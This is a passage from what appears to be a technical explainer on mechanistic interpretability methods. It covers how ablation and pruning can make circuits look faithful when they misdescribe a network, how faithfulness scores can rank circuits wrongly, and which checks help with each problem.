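The head is number 7 in layer 10, counting from zero, and is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues identified as working against the right answer. In the three-edge circuit, it seems to produce the right answer instead. This is probably because the circuit supplies nothing to the head's query and key inputs, so the head attends equally to every token. If it lowers the score of each name it reads, it lowers the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" appears twice. In the intact network, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers the score of "Mary".

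Similar problems occur in transformers that researchers train with mostly zero weights to make their circuits easier to read. To find a circuit in such a network, an optimizer removes as many nodes as it can while keeping task performance high. In one pronoun task, a head in the full network attended to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly, and the circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded only to names.

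Pruning can find a circuit for a task that the network never learned. One circuit predicted "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name with more than 95% accuracy, even though these continuations make no sense. It needed about 30 nodes, while a circuit for choosing the right pronoun needed about 10. High accuracy alone therefore didn't show that the network had learned the task, though the circuit's larger size gave some indication that it hadn't.

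A circuit can pass the threshold and still misdescribe the network because removing a node also changes the inputs to every later node. An optimizer choosing among thousands of nodes has many ways to find removals whose side effects happen to push the output in the right direction. EAP-IG is less prone to this because it ranks the edges once and doesn't try different combinations until one works.

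Pruned circuits can also behave differently from the network on new kinds of prompts. In another pronoun task, the training prompts always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could identify the right pronoun from either name. Many of the pruned circuits used the wrong person's name and failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full network still got 81% of those prompts right. Testing the circuits on more prompts of the original kind wouldn't have revealed the difference.

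### When the more faithful circuit is worse

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* also measures how often the worse of two equal-sized circuits gets the better faithfulness score. The researchers scored each circuit by the KL divergence between its predictions and the network's on 100 prompts. They then tested it on 100 other prompts, usually by checking how often it gave the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer was correct.

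On four language-model tasks, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second test in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Both tests used replacement values from other prompts. EAP-IG had the highest rate of these reversals, but in those pairs the circuit with the better faithfulness score was only 1.1 percentage points worse on average. That is about one prompt in 100, which makes many of these reversals too small to affect how we would describe the network.

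The errors can be much larger with zeros. To rule out faults in the search, the researchers took circuits from earlier studies and swapped some of their edges. On Greater-Than, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness with zeros in 53% of pairs, and it was worse by an average of 26 percentage points. They also tested small networks built to contain a known circuit. In one of these, an altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness with zeros than the known one 72% of the time, though the altered circuits that scored higher were 61 points worse on average.

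However, the second test always used replacement values from other prompts, even when the faithfulness score used zeros. A large disagreement may therefore partly mean that a circuit works with one kind of replacement but not the other. Neither test directly measures what the circuit does inside the intact network.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* attributes the reversals to what it calls context distortion, in which ablation gives a circuit's parts inputs they wouldn't normally receive. To test this, the researchers selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts. They restored some of the intact network's values outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one such restoration gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score on both sets.

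This supports the explanation, but the search could try up to 50 sets of values for each pair, so to judge the strength of the evidence we would also want to know how often the same procedure reverses rankings that were right to begin with. Restoring only about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough in 60 pairs, which is more persuasive. A few unusual inputs can therefore determine which circuit looks more faithful.

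### Parts that every task needs

A circuit may contain parts that the network uses, but we may still learn little about the task from it. Li and Subramani, for example, identified circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models. For each prompt, they selected the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks, and a task's circuit consisted of the parts they selected for at least half of its prompts. Setting a task's own circuit to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than setting another task's circuit to zero.

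These circuits were found with EAP-IG. With another scoring method, relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points, so part of the problem comes from how researchers choose the components. For most tasks, though, deleting an EAP-IG circuit did more damage than deleting the same number and types of components at random. A circuit's components can therefore be important without being important specifically for its task.

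Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, deleting a task's own circuit reduced performance by 29.4 points more than deleting another task's. But these circuits described individual prompts poorly. In the median case, the neurons in the task's circuit made up only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a single prompt, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. Heads and MLP blocks recur across tasks as well as prompts.

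Low specificity may also reflect how the network works rather than a fault in the search. Li and Subramani suggest that networks may reuse general operations for many tasks, which could help them handle new situations. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. It would be misleading to describe these parts as specific to IOI, even though they belong in a circuit for that task.

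The result may not apply to the edge circuits in most threshold studies, which can omit some of an MLP block's connections. Hanna and colleagues' edge circuits shared many MLP edges but still performed badly on most other tasks.

### Which checks help with which problems?

No single check covers all these problems. The table lists a useful one for each, along with its main weakness.

| Possible problem | Useful check | Main weakness |
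|---|---|---|
| Many circuits of this size would score as well | Test random circuits with the same size and types of parts | Easy to beat if the random edges don't connect |
| The circuit leaves out backups | Remove the circuit and see whether the network still does the task | Very different circuits can each pass |
| The circuit isn't specific to the task | Remove other tasks' circuits too | Removing whole components may hide specific connections |
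| The circuit doesn't explain mistakes | Use fresh prompts and report agreement on right and wrong answers separately | Needs enough mistakes, and many may be near-ties |
| The circuit works differently from the network | Try new kinds of prompts and compare the parts' activity in the circuit and the intact network | The new prompts may not expose the difference |
| The search found one circuit among many | Repeat it with several seeds or prompt samples | Different edges may express the same mechanism |
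| Faithfulness prefers a worse circuit | Compare rankings using another kind of ablation and held-out prompts | Both tests may distort the circuit's inputs |

Random circuits are most informative when they resemble the circuit under test. Makou and colleagues found that all of their copying circuits beat 100 random circuits with the same number of edges, but they drew the random edges from the whole graph without requiring them to connect. A random circuit with no path from the input to the output is bound to fail. Zhang and colleagues set a harder standard by comparing the heads they added to the IOI circuit with random additions of the same structure. The chosen heads raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14% to 75%, but the median random addition also raised it, to 29%, so the choice of heads may not explain the whole increase.

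EAP-IG gives the same ranking for the same model and prompts, whatever the random seed, so researchers repeating a search have to draw new prompts to see how much the circuit varies. They should then test each circuit on the prompts used to find the others, because overlap alone can't show whether the circuits work differently. Makou and colleagues combined their three runs by keeping only the edges that appeared in most of them, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points.
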